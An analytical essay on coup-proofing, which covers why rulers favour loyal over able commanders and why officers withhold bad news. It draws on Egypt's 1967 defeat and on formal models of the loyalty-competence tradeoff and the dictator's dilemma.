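# Coup-proofing and the corruption of military information reaching rulers

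## What coup-proofing is and what a ruler needs to know

Coup-proofing is the term political scientists use for measures a ruler takes to make his armed forces less likely to attempt a coup or to succeed at one. Most of these measures change who commands troops, who may speak to whom, and what happens to officers the ruler distrusts. These changes also affect what he hears about his army, his enemies and the course of a war.

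Egypt's defeat by Israel in 1967 is an example. In late May, with war close, President Gamal Abdel Nasser asked his old friend Abdel Hakim Amer, who commanded the armed forces, whether the troops were ready. "Everything is ready," Amer replied, according to Al Majalla's *The 1967 Naksa relived through the memoirs of Abdel Nasser’s top generals*, which compares the recollections of several men around Nasser. The air force commander forecast losses of no more than 10 percent. Israeli aircraft attacked on 5 June and destroyed 85 percent of the Egyptian air force within four hours, as estimated by Mohammad Fawzi, then chief of staff. At headquarters that day, Amer told Abdul Latif al-Baghdadi, a former deputy of Nasser's, that his side had shot down 73 Israeli planes. When Nasser came in the evening and asked about Egypt's own losses, Amer said the list was incomplete. Nasser insisted, and Amer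 read from a list in front of him that 47 aircraft were left, 35 of them usable.

The men who wrote these memoirs had reasons to blame Amer, who died in custody that September. Manosevitz (2015), in *Reconstructing A Shattered Egyptian Army*, a review for the CIA's journal, notes that Fawzi seems to admit no mistakes of his own. The sources also differ on details. Anwar Sadat, who later succeeded Nasser, reached headquarters at about eleven and heard that forty enemy planes were down, according to his French memoir, al-Sadate's *À la recherche d'une identité* (1978), but Al Majalla's extract gives four. Still, the outline of the story is probably sound, because Aboul-Enein (2005), in *The Heikal Papers*, reports that Nasser was already complaining on 9 June to his confidant, the journalist Mohammed Heikal, that Amer had hidden losses from him.

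### Coups and the measures against them

A coup is an attempt by members of the state's own elite, usually officers, to seize power from the ruler by force or the threat of it. Scholars word the definition differently but agree that the plotters are insiders. The dataset in *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010* (Powell and Thyne 2011) covers illegal, open attempts by soldiers or other state elites to unseat the executive. An attempt counts as successful if the plotters hold power for at least seven days. Invasions, popular uprisings and rebellions by groups outside the government are not coups. An assassination alone is not a coup either, because coup plotters want to control the state as well as remove the ruler.

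Coups are common enough, and succeed often enough, to give rulers good reason to fear them. The Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project*, a registry at the University of Illinois, lists 472 successful coups and 408 failed attempts between 1945 and early 2026, along with 281 conspiracies. Syria alone had fifteen successful coups between 1949 and 1970. Hafez al-Asad then took power and was still president almost three decades later.

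*Coup-Proofing* (Quinlivan 1999) identifies five practices that Asad and the rulers of Saudi Arabia and Iraq all used to prevent coups. One is to fill the posts from which a coup could start with people tied to the ruler by family, tribe or sect, while opening the rest of the state to others. The size of the ruler's community limits how many posts it can fill. To supply 10,000 men aged 20 to 39, roughly the lower ranks of one division, a community must number more than 70,000 even if every man of that age serves. The Alawites, Asad's sect, made up about 12 percent of Syrians, and Saddam Hussein's tribe about 0.1 percent of Iraqis. A ruler who wants a large army therefore has to arm men he does not trust.

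A ruler guarding against a coup builds a parallel military beside the regular one. This is a form of counterbalancing, or setting up rival armed forces or security services so that no one of them can seize power alone. The parallel force has to be loyal, close to the capital and well enough armed to fight any disloyal units that appear there, though it need not be able to win a civil war. It should answer to the ruler through some channel other than the defence ministry. Saudi Arabia placed its main National Guard garrisons between the capital and the regular army, which it stationed near the borders. Such a force can itself threaten the ruler. In early 1984, after Syria's Hafez al-Asad had fallen ill, his brother Rifaat's Defense Companies faced other guard units in Damascus for about a month before Rifaat backed down.

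Rulers set up several security services for the same reason. The agencies have overlapping duties, watch the army and one another, and each report directly to the ruler. In 1973, when Iraq had a single security chief, he came close to a successful coup. According to an account Quinlivan quotes, Asad dealt with subordinates mainly by telephoning them. Perhaps three or four security chiefs had the right to call him, but field commanders with bad news apparently did not.

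Quinlivan's fourth practice is technical training for officers. Regimes may train them well even while trying to break up the officer corps as a group with its own loyalties. He thinks the training deters coups, because a skilled officer who sees a parallel force in his way will conclude that he needs several times its strength. That would mean more units, more conspirators and more messages for the security services to intercept. The fifth practice is money, which pays for the other practices and binds whole groups to the regime. Saudi Arabia and Iraq used oil revenue, and Syria used favours such as import licences.

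Some scholars, such as Sudduth (2016) in *Coup-proofing and civil war*, reserve the term for measures that reduce the army's ability to stage a coup. They exclude pay and privileges, which buy goodwill but leave the army better equipped to act if it turns against the ruler. The wider sense suits a study of what rulers hear, since a well-paid officer with much to lose also has a reason to keep quiet. The statistical studies Sudduth surveys have mixed results on whether coup-proofing prevents coups, so its effect is less certain than the long reigns of these three regimes suggest. One study found that large paramilitary forces were associated with fewer coup attempts, while the number of rival forces made no difference.

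### Where the measures touch the army

Quinlivan's list describes what a ruler builds, while Talmadge (2016), in *Different Threats, Different Militaries*, examines practices inside the regular army. She compares, in four areas, the practices suited to conventional war with those suited to preventing coups.

| Area | Army organized to fight | Army organized to prevent coups |
|---|---|---|
| Promotion | By merit; poor performers lose their commands | By loyalty, family or sect; proven skill in combat can harm a career |
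| Training | Rigorous, realistic, with small and large units | Restricted, few units at a time, little or no live fire, above all near the capital |
| Command | Much authority in the field, one clear chain | Centralized even for tactical matters; the ruler controls key units directly; officers rotate often |
| Information management | Free exchange up, down and sideways | Little contact between units, distorted reports upward, surveillance of officers |

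Information has its own row, but the practices in the other three rows affect it too. Promotion determines who writes the reports (the choice between able officers and loyal ones is known as the loyalty-competence tradeoff). Training produces much of the evidence about what an army can do, and a general who has never been allowed to move a whole division on exercise cannot honestly say whether it would hold together. Under centralized command, every local decision has to wait for a report to reach the top. Restrictions on communication also keep officers from comparing notes with their neighbours, and Talmadge expects a "shoot the messenger" climate in which officers hesitate to give superiors unwelcome news.

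Talmadge argues that rulers with real enemies abroad accept this because coups happen fast. Insurgencies, protests and even most invasions leave a government some time to respond, whereas a ruler who underestimates a coup rarely gets another chance. She expects the fear of coups to be greatest where institutions are weak and the army and government have a history of conflict. Personalist regimes, in which one leader controls appointments and policy unchecked by a party or a junta, are especially prone to it. A ruler's priorities can shift, as they did in the Soviet Union, which followed the coup-prevention pattern from 1937 to 1941. Stalin moved toward the other pattern as Germany became the greater threat to his rule.

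Talmadge disputes Quinlivan's point about skilled officers. She argues that rulers who fear coups hold back military expertise because a competent army is better able to remove them. The two may disagree less than their wording suggests, since Quinlivan's evidence is a system of academies and staff colleges, while Talmadge is concerned with live fire and the movement of units. A ruler can send his officers to school and still forbid them to practise together. Talmadge's argument matters more for the question of information, because an army discovers its own faults in field exercises.

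### Three kinds of military information

A ruler who is fighting a war, or considering one, needs to know the enemy's strength and intentions, the capability of his own forces, and the state of the battle. Different people hold each kind of information.

Intelligence services, diplomats, reconnaissance units and friendly governments gather information about the enemy. It normally goes to an agency's headquarters, where analysts compare reports, and from there to the ruler or his security council. Several of these sources are outside the army, so he can check one against another. Nasser was able to do this in May 1967. The Soviet president passed him a warning that Israel intended to put nine to eleven battalions on the Syrian border, and Egypt's ambassador in Syria cabled that an attack was imminent. Nasser sent Fawzi to look, and Fawzi found no build-up.

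It is harder for a ruler to check his own army's capability, because nearly everyone who knows about it serves under the commanders he would be checking. Junior officers know which tanks run and which crews have fired live rounds. They report this through readiness returns, inspections and exercise reports. Each headquarters condenses what it receives before passing it up, and the general staff gives the ruler a summary. In *Shaping Strategy*, a comparative study of how states judge their military options, Brooks (2008) stresses that even political leaders who understand military matters have too much else to run, and must rely on those who manage the forces every day.

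In Egypt, information was lost or distorted at more than one point. Fawzi had endorsed reports in 1966 that the defence against Israel was "becoming compromised", and he later found one of them in Amer's safe. After the war, Heikal charged that the air force commanders had claimed a three-to-one superiority over Israel when the reverse was true, according to the JTA news report *Editor Blames Egypt's Ex-Air Force Chiefs for False Claim*. (Heikal was close to Nasser, and the charge shifted blame away from Nasser.) By Heikal's account, however, the General Staff did tell both Nasser and Amer that the forces could not fully absorb their Soviet weapons before 1972.

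Units in contact with the enemy are the first to learn how a battle is going. They report by radio or telephone to the headquarters above them, which passes the news up the chain to the supreme command. The news loses most of its value within hours. A ruler has one unusual way to check these reports, which is to listen to the enemy. On the morning of 5 June, al-Baghdadi learned from Israeli radio that Israeli pilots had hit 150 Egyptian planes before they could take off. He then went to headquarters and heard about the 73 Israeli planes.

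### The chain from fear to bad decisions

The claim that coup-proofing leaves rulers misinformed has four steps. A ruler fears a coup, so he takes measures to protect himself. Those measures lead his subordinates to send him distorted reports. The reports then lead him to make bad decisions, such as starting a war he would otherwise have avoided, fighting on when he should stop, or giving orders to units that no longer exist.

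Each link needs its own evidence. Nobody can observe a ruler's fear directly, so Talmadge uses institutions and past conflict as signs of it. Nasser's actions after the defeat hint at such fear. He invited Amer to dinner and told him he was under house arrest, Time reported, while military police arrested more than 100 colonels and generals suspected of discontent.

The serious disagreement is over whether coup-proofing distorts the reports that reach a ruler. Brooks breaks a state's strategic assessment into four parts: how freely soldiers and politicians share information, how well they coordinate military plans with political aims, how honestly the army examines itself and its enemies, and how clear it is who makes the final decision. She expects the worst results where ruler and commanders share power and disagree, because each side then keeps what it knows to itself. Where the ruler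 clearly dominates, she expects information to reach him more readily, though open debate may suffer. This complicates the simple claim that coup-proofing corrupts information, because successful coup-proofing is one way a ruler comes to dominate. Brooks also shows that the same autocracy can do much better. A few years after Nasser, Sadat worked out a limited war plan with his commanders and overruled them when he had to.

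Egypt in 1967 fits her account at least as well as it fits the chain. Amer had risen from major to field marshal through politics, as officers tend to do under rulers who prize loyalty. But by then he was competing with Nasser for control of military policy, and Nasser told Heikal he regretted not dismissing Amer in 1961. Amer could mislead the president partly because the president did not control him. The main question is whether officers who can no longer resist a ruler also become unwilling to tell him the truth.

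Brooks allows that badly informed states sometimes muddle through, because their enemies make mistakes too. The usual worry about such states is false optimism, a belief that one's chance of winning is higher than the available facts warrant. In bargaining theories of war, this belief leads a state to demand more than its opponent will concede without fighting.

Defeat is weak evidence that coup-proofing corrupted a ruler's information, because coup-proofing also weakens armies directly. Before the 1973 war Syria gave its new T-62 tanks to the guards and two favoured divisions, and sent other divisions to make the initial assault on Israeli lines without them. This hurt Syria's war effort whether or not anyone deceived Asad. To test whether a ruler's information was corrupted, one has to find out what he was told and what his subordinates knew when they told him.

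A report is distorted, in the sense used here, when someone along the way believed otherwise and changed or withheld it because of how those above would react. Candor is reporting what one believes to be true when the ruler will not like it. Much bad information involves no lack of candor. When visitors asked Amer how many aircraft he had lost, he said he did not know exactly, because he did not know how many he had started with. If that was true, the problem was incompetence. Promoting officers for loyalty may well have caused it, but the remedy is better officers, since sparing people who report bad news would not help.

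Secrecy can block a true report even when the sender wants it to get through. Mahmud Riad, then foreign minister, writes that a coded message from Ajloun in Jordan warned of Israeli aircraft heading for Egypt on 5 June, but the Egyptians could not read it in time because they had changed their ciphers that day. Officers deceived by the enemy can also pass on false information in good faith. Sadat accuses Moshe Dayan, Israel's new defence minister, of deliberately trying to persuade the Arabs that Israel did not intend to fight, though Sadat thought the situation too plain for this to work.

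A ruler may also disbelieve accurate information or fail to act on it. According to Aboul-Enein, Nasser trusted the Soviet warning over Fawzi's inspection of the Syrian border. According to Brooks, he learned that the warning was false and escalated anyway. In both accounts, an accurate report reached him and did not change his course. Sources disagree about what he expected Israel to do. Riad, Fawzi and Sadat all recall him predicting, days ahead, that Israel would attack by 5 June at the latest, while Aboul-Enein, drawing on Heikal, describes him as confident that diplomacy was holding. If the three memoirs are right, Nasser understood Israel's plans well enough but lacked an accurate account of his own air force.

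## Why rulers choose loyal commanders over able ones

Nasser left Amer, a friend who owed his rank to politics, in charge of his armed forces. Political scientists explain such choices by the guardianship dilemma, in which an army strong enough to protect a ruler is also strong enough to remove him. *The Guardianship Dilemma* (McMahon and Slantchev, 2015) cites a count in which coups account for more than two-thirds of the unconstitutional changes of leader in dictatorships between 1945 and 2002.

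The dilemma concerns how strong an army should be, and the loyalty-competence tradeoff applies the same reasoning to its commanders. The skills that help a general beat a foreign army also help him organize a coup, so a ruler may prefer a less able general whom he need not fear. Milton Obote of Uganda came to fear Idi Amin's cunning and demoted him to limit his influence, but Amin still overthrew him in 1971.

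### The choice in numbers

The figures in this example are illustrative. A ruler can give his army to an able commander or to a loyal one. Betrayal always costs the ruler his office. Defeat costs him his office only some of the time, since rulers do outlast lost wars, as Nasser did. Call the probability that defeat topples him d. He survives if his commander stays loyal and he then either wins the war or outlasts the defeat:

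survival = (1 − chance of betrayal) × (1 − chance of defeat × d)

| | Able commander | Loyal commander |
|---|---|---|
| Wins the war | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Betrays the ruler | 0.15 | 0.02 |
| Ruler survives if d = 0.3 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| Ruler survives if d = 0.6 | 0.75 | 0.69 |

When d is 0.3, the ruler does better with the loyal commander, who lowers the chance of victory from 80 to 50 percent but raises the ruler's chance of survival by about three percentage points. The abler commander becomes the better choice once d rises above about 0.41.

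The value of d depends largely on the enemy. A defeated ruler will probably stay in power if the enemy wants only a border province, but not if it means to march on the capital. Foreign danger can therefore lead a ruler to reduce coup-proofing, which fits Stalin's shift as Germany became the greater threat and Saddam Hussein's relaxation of control over his army after 1986. But the ruler acts on his own estimate of d, so if he thinks the enemy is weaker or less ambitious than it is, he will keep his loyalists too long.

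The example assumes that the able man is more likely to betray the ruler. If his chance of betrayal fell from 0.15 to below about 0.11, the ruler would choose him even when d is 0.3. The formal models are attempts to explain this difference in the risk of betrayal, but according to one of them it should not affect whom the ruler appoints.

### An able adviser knows when betrayal pays

The economists Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin published *Dictators and Their Viziers* in 2011. Gehlbach, in *Dictators and Their Viziers, Absent and Present*, calls it the first model of the tradeoff between loyalty and ability. In the model, the vizier, a sultan's chief minister, can judge the strength of the ruler's enemy better than the ruler can. An able vizier judges it more accurately, so he has a better idea of when betrayal would benefit him. The ruler therefore hires someone less able, who is easier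 to keep loyal, but not a fool, who would waste resources on a harmless enemy. In a 2013 Moscow Times column, *Why Yes Men Are So Incompetent*, one of the two economists called the work a "toy model" and compared it to the simplified atom of school physics, which gives a rough idea of how things work but no precise forecasts.

Egorov and Sonin (2026), in *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?*, simplify the model. The ruler first chooses his adviser's ability, which is the probability, between one half and one, that the adviser correctly judges whether the ruler is vulnerable to a challenger. The adviser then makes this judgement and learns what the challenger would pay him after a change of power. The ruler sees neither. After the adviser reports, the ruler chooses between a costly policy that keeps him safe and a free one that brings him down if he is vulnerable. An honest adviser receives his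 wage. An adviser who falsely reassures the ruler receives the challenger's reward if the ruler falls and is punished if the ruler survives.

The adviser has no reason to lie unless his reading is that the ruler is vulnerable. He then weighs the reward against the chance that he has misread the situation. Let w be his wage, π the punishment, q the probability that the ruler is vulnerable and θ the adviser's accuracy. He lies if the reward is greater than

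w + (w + π) × (1 − q)(1 − θ) / (qθ)

Suppose the ruler is vulnerable half the time, the wage is 1 and the punishment is 4. An adviser who is right 60 percent of the time will lie only for a reward above 4.3. One who is right 90 percent of the time will lie for anything above 1.6, because he is surer that the ruler will fall. Egorov and Sonin find this tradeoff between loyalty and ability even though they assume that an adviser's sympathy with the opposition is unrelated to his ability.

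A ruler can fall because his adviser lies or because his adviser honestly misreads the danger. A less able adviser lies less often but makes more mistakes. If a ruler who chose one falls, an investigator who looks for dishonest reports might find none.

### Repression raises the cost of losing office

In the 2026 model, the ruler picks a less able adviser when losing office would leave him much worse off than keeping it. He picks an abler one when safe policies are burdensome, because good advice spares him needless precautions.

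Egorov and Sonin then let the ruler's own conduct affect what happens to him if he loses power. After each struggle for power, the winner decides whether to execute the loser. A loser he spares will challenge him again, unless one of them dies first. If he executes the loser, a new challenger appears in the next period only some of the time. But the execution gives him a record of repression, and a later winner will think him too dangerous to spare. Because he expects to be killed if he loses power, he puts more weight on loyalty, appoints worse advisers and makes worse decisions. Egorov and Sonin call this stage "degenerate autocracy".

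The model always has an equilibrium in which every winner represses the losers, because a ruler who expects to be executed whatever he does gains nothing by sparing them. Under some conditions it also has one in which winners spare losers, and rulers can then risk choosing abler advisers. Losers do sometimes return to power, as in nineteenth-century Mexico, where 17 of 54 leaders held the office more than once.

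The commander example shows the same effect if the ruler also values victory for its own sake. When d is 0.3, the probability that the commander stays loyal and wins is 0.68 for the able commander and 0.49 for the loyal one. The ruler should choose the able commander unless he values keeping office more than about 5.6 times as much as winning the war. A ruler who could retire abroad might value office less than that, while one who expects to be executed if he loses power probably values it more.

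The argument is weaker when extended from palace plots to foreign policy. Egorov and Sonin say that incompetent advisers will also give bad advice where betrayal is not an option, and they blame several disastrous wars on inner circles that failed to warn the ruler. But their model covers only judgement about the ruler's vulnerability at home, and a real adviser who is naive about plots could still be shrewd about a neighbour's air force. They also mention an apparent counterexample, Franco, who brought in capable economic reformers in 1957–59, well into his rule. They think the case fits their argument, since repression in Spain had fallen sharply by then.

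### An able general with fewer troops

McMahon and Slantchev think rulers can avoid the tradeoff between loyalty and ability. They find it odd that the vizier's ability in the 2011 model has no effect on whether he can defeat the enemy. If less able viziers lose wars, a ruler has much less reason to save money by hiring them.

Ability in their own model means skill at fighting. The ruler chooses a general, the social group he comes from, and the resources he will command. The general then decides whether to attempt a coup. Afterwards an outside threat arrives, and whoever holds power has to face it. The usual account of the guardianship dilemma leaves out this last step, in which a general who has seized power inherits the ruler's enemies.

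In McMahon and Slantchev's model, a general's strength is his skill multiplied by his resources. His chance of beating any opponent is his strength divided by their combined strength, and the ruler's palace defences have a strength of 1. In their graphs, a loyal general receives benefits worth 0.25, ruling is worth 1, and attempting a coup reduces the general's payoff by 0.30.

If the outside threat has a strength of 1, the best army for meeting it, given the army's cost, has a strength of 3. A coup then succeeds with probability 0.75, and the new ruler beats the threat with probability 0.75, so the coup is worth 0.56 − 0.30, or 0.26. Loyalty is worth 0.25 × 0.75, or 0.19, so the general rebels. If the threat has a strength of 4, the best army also has a strength of 4. A coup then succeeds with probability 0.8, but the new ruler beats the threat only half the time. The coup is now worth 0.10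 and loyalty 0.125, so the general stays loyal despite having a stronger army.

When the threat is small, the ruler keeps the best general available and cuts his resources. In the example, he reduces the army's strength from 3 to about 2.2, the point at which a coup is no longer worthwhile. Hiring a less able general would also weaken the army, but the ruler would then pay for resources that the general wastes, and an able general costs him no more. As long as the ruler knows how large the threat is, no coup happens, though his army may be weaker than it should be.

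In McMahon and Slantchev's model, coups happen only when the general knows the size of the threat and the ruler does not. If the ruler arms fully against a threat of 4 and the real threat is 1, he has equipped a general who will rebel. If he prepares for 1 and the real threat is 4, he is safe from his general, but his army wins about 35 percent of the time instead of 50. The model takes the ruler's ignorance as given. If Talmadge is right that coup-proofing distorts the reports officers send upward, a ruler who coup-proofs may know even less about the threat and so make a coup more likely.

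McMahon and Slantchev would expect coups to be most common in long periods of peace, when ruler and officers can disagree about untested threats, and least common in long wars. They cite studies that find fewer coups during wars and crises, but this is weak support because war also sends soldiers away from the capital. They mention Syria to show that enemies outlast coups, since relations with Israel stayed tense while one Syrian government after another fell. But Syria is an awkward case for them, because its officers rebelled repeatedly with a dangerous enemy next door. The model can explain this only if Israel looked less threatening to the officers than to the rulers they overthrew.

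Much of the argument depends on the assumption that skill and resources are interchangeable, which I would also question. A coup may need only a few units near the capital and a leader whom other officers trust. Cutting a famous general's budget does little to his standing and may weaken him more against a foreign army than in a coup, so the ruler might do better to replace him.

### Soldiers who stand aside

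*Reframing the Guardianship Dilemma* (Paine, 2022) considers a ruler who needs soldiers to defend him against popular uprisings and rebellions. These soldiers can stage a coup, or they can let the outsiders win, which Paine calls defection. A competent army often survives a change of regime intact, so it has little reason to save the ruler. He can instead rely on a personalist force, which fights less well but has more reason to defend him because it loses everything if he falls.

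Paine derives the condition for loyalty in his *Supporting Information for "Reframing the Guardianship Dilemma"*. Let p be the chance that a loyal army defeats the outsiders. Soldiers who stand aside get whatever the new regime offers them, and soldiers who fight and lose keep only a share γ of that. Ignoring coups, a competent army fights only if it values the present regime at no less than (1 − γ)/p + γ times what it expects under the next one. If γ is one half, that multiple is about 1.1 when p is 0.8 and rises to 1.5 when stronger outsiders reduce p to 0.5. So although a growing threat makes a coup less attractive, as McMahon and Slantchev argue, it also gives soldiers more reason to stand aside.

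The ruler's choice then depends on how his soldiers can expect to fare after he is gone. If they would fare badly, he picks the competent army once the threat is large enough, but if they would fare well, he picks the personalist force however large the threat. Paine concludes that only radical movements, which endanger everyone in the regime's elite, make a competent army loyal. This narrows the lesson of the commander example. Paine writes about domestic opponents, but the reasoning should extend to foreign enemies. A ruler has little reason to trust able commanders against an enemy who wants him gone and would keep his officers on.

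The proofs show that under some conditions a competent army would rather stand aside than seize power, so the risk of a coup is zero. If the army's prospects under a new regime improve further, the ruler switches to the personalist force, and the risk of a coup rises. He accepts the higher risk because these soldiers are more likely to defend him. Coup statistics may therefore show more coups against rulers who choose loyalists than against those who do not.

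### Whether ability and disloyalty go together

Scholars who link ability to disloyalty explain it differently. Egorov and Sonin point to able subordinates' better judgement. In *The Loyalty-Competence Trade-Off in Dictatorships and Outside Options for Subordinates*, Zakharov (2016) models each subordinate as choosing how loyal to be based on what he could expect elsewhere. An able subordinate has less to fear from a change of ruler because he would be useful to the next one too.

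Gehlbach describes a newer model, built with Zhaotian Luo and Spencer Pantoja, in which the subordinate can seize power himself. Rulers in the model generally recruit people who are "neither too incompetent nor too competent". The danger of an able subordinate depends partly on how well the ruler would do in a contest with him, so abler rulers accept abler subordinates. Atatürk could rely on İsmet İnönü for most of his fifteen years in power, while Amin had no regular right-hand man and often served as his own defence minister.

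McMahon and Slantchev argue against the view that Saddam Hussein, the best-known example, preferred loyal commanders to able ones. They traced the 27 men besides Saddam who served in Iraq's high command in 1987 and 1988, after years of war had shown which commanders were able. If he had valued skill only while Iran threatened him, he should have removed them once the war ended. Eleven kept their posts and eight were promoted. Two retired, one died in combat and one in an accident, and the fate of four is unknown. Even if Saddam purged all four, he kept 76 percent of the men, not counting the two who died.

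McMahon and Slantchev call this evidence suggestive, but they do not discuss one of its limits. These men had already passed years of political screening, so their careers show that Saddam kept able officers he trusted. Their careers show little about able officers he did not trust, who may never have risen so high. The count also assumes that the death reported as accidental was an accident. Saddam's weak commanders of 1980 are ambiguous evidence as well, because he seems to have believed that a good party man would make a good general. If so, he misjudged their ability rather than knowingly giving up skill for loyalty.

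Regimes founded by rebels are stronger evidence against the premise. Meng and Paine find in *Power Sharing and Authoritarian Stability* that such regimes are typically very durable. Rebel leaders have to give their best commanders real control to win battles, and after victory their long history together makes promises to share power believable. These commanders have the skill and standing to lead a coup but a good reason not to. In the commander example, an able man who was no more likely to betray than the loyalist would be the better choice at any level of danger. Few rulers can copy this, because it requires fighting a long war alongside their commanders before taking power.

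Most of these models cover commanders' skill but not the information that reaches the ruler. In Paine's model, competence only makes the army better at fighting. In Gehlbach's, an able subordinate helps the ruler extract wealth or control the economy. McMahon and Slantchev make the ruler's ignorance central, but their general knows the true threat regardless of his ability, so appointing a less able one would not leave the ruler worse informed. Only Egorov and Sonin connect the choice of a loyalist to worse information, and in their model the adviser fears punishment for false reassurance but never for bad news.

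## Why officers withhold bad news when candor is punished

Officers who have no offer from a challenger and want their ruler to win his wars still have a reason to lie to him if he treats bad news as a sign of disloyalty or failure. Their motive differs from that of the disloyal vizier, who lies because a challenger will reward him for it.

### The officer's choice

Consider a brigade commander who knows that half his tanks do not run. He is loyal and good at his job, and the fault may lie with the supply service. Headquarters asks whether his brigade is ready. If he says no, he pays a penalty C, which might be a missed promotion, dismissal or arrest. If he says yes, his superiors find out with probability p, and he then pays a penalty L. Leaving aside his conscience, he will lie if

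p × L < C

Suppose a commander's penalty is 2 for candor and 10 for a lie that is discovered. He lies if he thinks the chance of discovery is below 20 percent. If the ruler suspects that officers who report unready brigades are making excuses not to fight, the penalty for candor might be 6, and the commander will lie unless he thinks the chance of discovery is at least 60 percent.

An officer's ability does not appear in the inequality. An abler officer knows the state of his brigade more exactly, but he has the same reason to hide it and may be better at hiding it. A ruler who replaced his loyalists with abler men would not get more honest reports unless he also changed the penalties.

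Coup-proofing affects the chance that a lie is discovered, the penalty for candor (C) and the penalty for lying (L). Usually only a serious exercise or a war exposes an unready brigade, and rulers who fear coups restrict exercises. They also rotate officers often, so another officer may hold the command by the time the truth comes out. The penalty for candor, by contrast, comes at once. It may also be heavier in such an army, because fixing an unready brigade takes more ammunition, live fire and troop movement, which a plotter would want too. A ruler who already shoots officers for failure has no worse punishment left for lying, and when C equals L, lying is the better choice unless discovery is certain. Rulers therefore face a loyalty-information tradeoff between measures that secure obedience and conditions in which subordinates report accurately.

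Many officers dislike lying, and a man who will ride into battle with his brigade wants its tanks repaired. Kartik, in *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, notes that most models of communication either let people lie freely or let them withhold facts but never falsify them. In his own model, people can lie but lose something by doing so. This is closer to a readiness return, since an inspector can count tanks but not morale. Because lying has this drawback, a ruler can get truthful reports from mildly frightened officers, but he loses them as the penalty for candor grows. Sun (2024) finds a similar threshold for an employee whose evaluator may fire her, who goes to the trouble of hiding bad news only when she gains enough by it.

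### Wintrobe's dilemma

The economist Ronald Wintrobe named the ruler's side of this problem the dictator's dilemma. The more people fear a ruler, the less he can know of what they really think. Wintrobe (1998), in *The Dictator's Dilemma*, illustrates this with the emperor Nero, who was prouder of his lyre playing than of anything else he had done. Greek cities sent him all their prizes for it and their delegates begged him to sing after dinner, so he decided that only the Greeks really listened.

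Wintrobe concluded that power makes a dictator less secure because he cannot tell how much support he has. For the same reason, Wintrobe (2001) argues, repression alone is not enough to keep him in office. Wintrobe is writing about popular support, but military reports can have the same problem. A frightened commander would report that his troops were ready whether or not they were, just as audiences would have applauded Nero whether or not they supported him.

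### What a shrewd ruler can recover

A shrewd ruler presumably knows this and discounts what he hears. Discounting helps him less than one might expect. Suppose he has 100 brigades, of which 50 are ready. The commanders of the ready brigades say so. Of the 50 commanders whose brigades are not ready, only one in five admits it. The ruler therefore receives 10 reports of "not ready" and 90 of "ready", and 50 of those 90 are true. The chance that a brigade is ready, given that its commander says it is, comes to

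0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8) = 0.56

Before the report, the ruler would have put the chance at 50 percent. The report has raised it by six points.

A ruler who believes his commanders' reports of 90 ready brigades may start a war because of them. A ruler who knows that about 40 of the reports are false avoids that mistake, but he does not know which 40. If he picks ten of the 90 brigades for an offensive, he should expect four or five to be unready, and the chance that all ten are ready is about one in 550. With honest reports, he could have picked ten ready brigades.

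He also has to know how much to discount, and the reports do not tell him. Very different armies would send him the same ten admissions:

| Unready brigades out of 100 | Share of their commanders who admit it | Reports of "not ready" |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 20% | 10 |
| 20 | 50% | 10 |
| 10 | 100% | 10 |

How many commanders admit that their brigades are unready depends partly on how the ruler behaves. Suppose 50 of his 100 brigades are unready and 30 of their commanders admit it. After he arrests a few of them, only 10 do. Reports of readiness rise from 70 to 90, although no brigade has changed. He could easily conclude that the arrests had improved the army.

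The share of bad news that reaches a ruler can fall to about 20 percent even if his officers are not terrified. In most organizations, someone at the bottom can report only to his supervisor, who decides how much to pass on, and so on up the chain. *Hierarchical Bayesian Persuasion* (2022) models this setting. If a brigade commander, a division commander and an army headquarters each pass on 60 percent of the bad news they receive, about 22 percent of it reaches the ruler.

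The same arithmetic applies to public support. *Is There Really a Dictator's Dilemma?* (Gehlbach, Luo and colleagues, 2024) models a ruler and an opposition, neither of whom knows whether the ruler is popular. If he is popular, the public shows support. If he is unpopular, the public may still show support, with a probability that rises with repression. Using the brigade figures, suppose the ruler is popular half the time and subjects hide their dislike 80 percent of the time. A public show of support then leaves a 44 percent chance that he is unpopular. He can mobilize his security forces, which keeps him in office but may be unnecessary. If he does nothing, he falls if the support was false and the opposition moves against him. With these numbers and an opposition ready to act, he should mobilize whenever the loss from doing so is less than 44 percent of the value he places on office.

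Gehlbach and colleagues accept Wintrobe's premise but doubt his conclusion that more repressive rulers are less secure. Repression hides discontent, but it also makes mobilizing easier, because the police are already on the payroll. In a mildly repressive regime, most public support is sincere, the opposition believes it is, and the ruler is safe without mobilizing. In a very repressive one, nobody trusts displays of support, but mobilizing is so easy that the ruler does it regardless. A ruler between these extremes may gamble that his support is real while the opposition gambles that it is not. Gehlbach and colleagues put Romania's Nicolae Ceaușescu in this middle group. He was visibly shocked in December 1989 when a crowd assembled by his own officials jeered him, and he was dead within four days.

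This defence of the repressive ruler does not carry over well to war. A large security force makes it easier to put down a revolt, but not to defeat a foreign army. The ruler in the model also gains when the opposition is as uncertain as he is, since doubtful opponents may not revolt. A foreign enemy does its own reconnaissance instead of depending on reports from the ruler's officers, so it may know more about his army than he does.

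### Yes-men and vague reports

Reports can go wrong even where nobody fears arrest. Prendergast (1993), in *A Theory of "Yes Men"*, considers an employer who has to pay for effort but can judge it only by his own opinion. In *Why Yes Men*, the economist Robin Hanson explains the mechanism using a boss who wants to know some number. The employee can work to estimate it, and the boss has a rougher estimate of his own. If nobody will ever learn the true number, the boss can reward the employee only for coming close to the boss's own estimate, so the employee has an incentive to find out what the boss thinks.

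Suppose an intelligence officer has evidence that the enemy has 20 divisions, but he has heard that the ruler believes it has 10, so he reports 14. The ruler gives the report twice the weight of his own view and settles on about 13, when an honest report would have brought him to about 17. Because the officer had already shifted the report toward the ruler's view, the ruler counts his own opinion twice and mistakes the report for confirmation. According to *Dysmemic Pressure* (2025), a paper on how organizations lose accurate information, an officer who reported 20 would risk doubts about his competence and an audit of his reasoning.

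Prendergast shows that a firm may do better to give up incentive pay so that its workers stay honest. He also finds that workers' desire to conform is likely to make decisions more centralized. If so, centralized command in armies whose rulers fear coups may be partly an effect of bad reporting as well as a cause.

Hanson thinks the theory overlooks that the bosses of real yes-men tend to make their opinions known. A boss who wanted honest estimates would hide his own view until the last moment and keep his subordinates from comparing notes. Hanson suggests that bosses want to show dominance, and that their own bosses will judge them by whether their subordinates agree with them. The desire to show dominance fits rulers, who often announce their military judgements in public. The concern about a superior's judgement fits the generals between a ruler and his brigades, who look better to him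 if everyone below them agrees.

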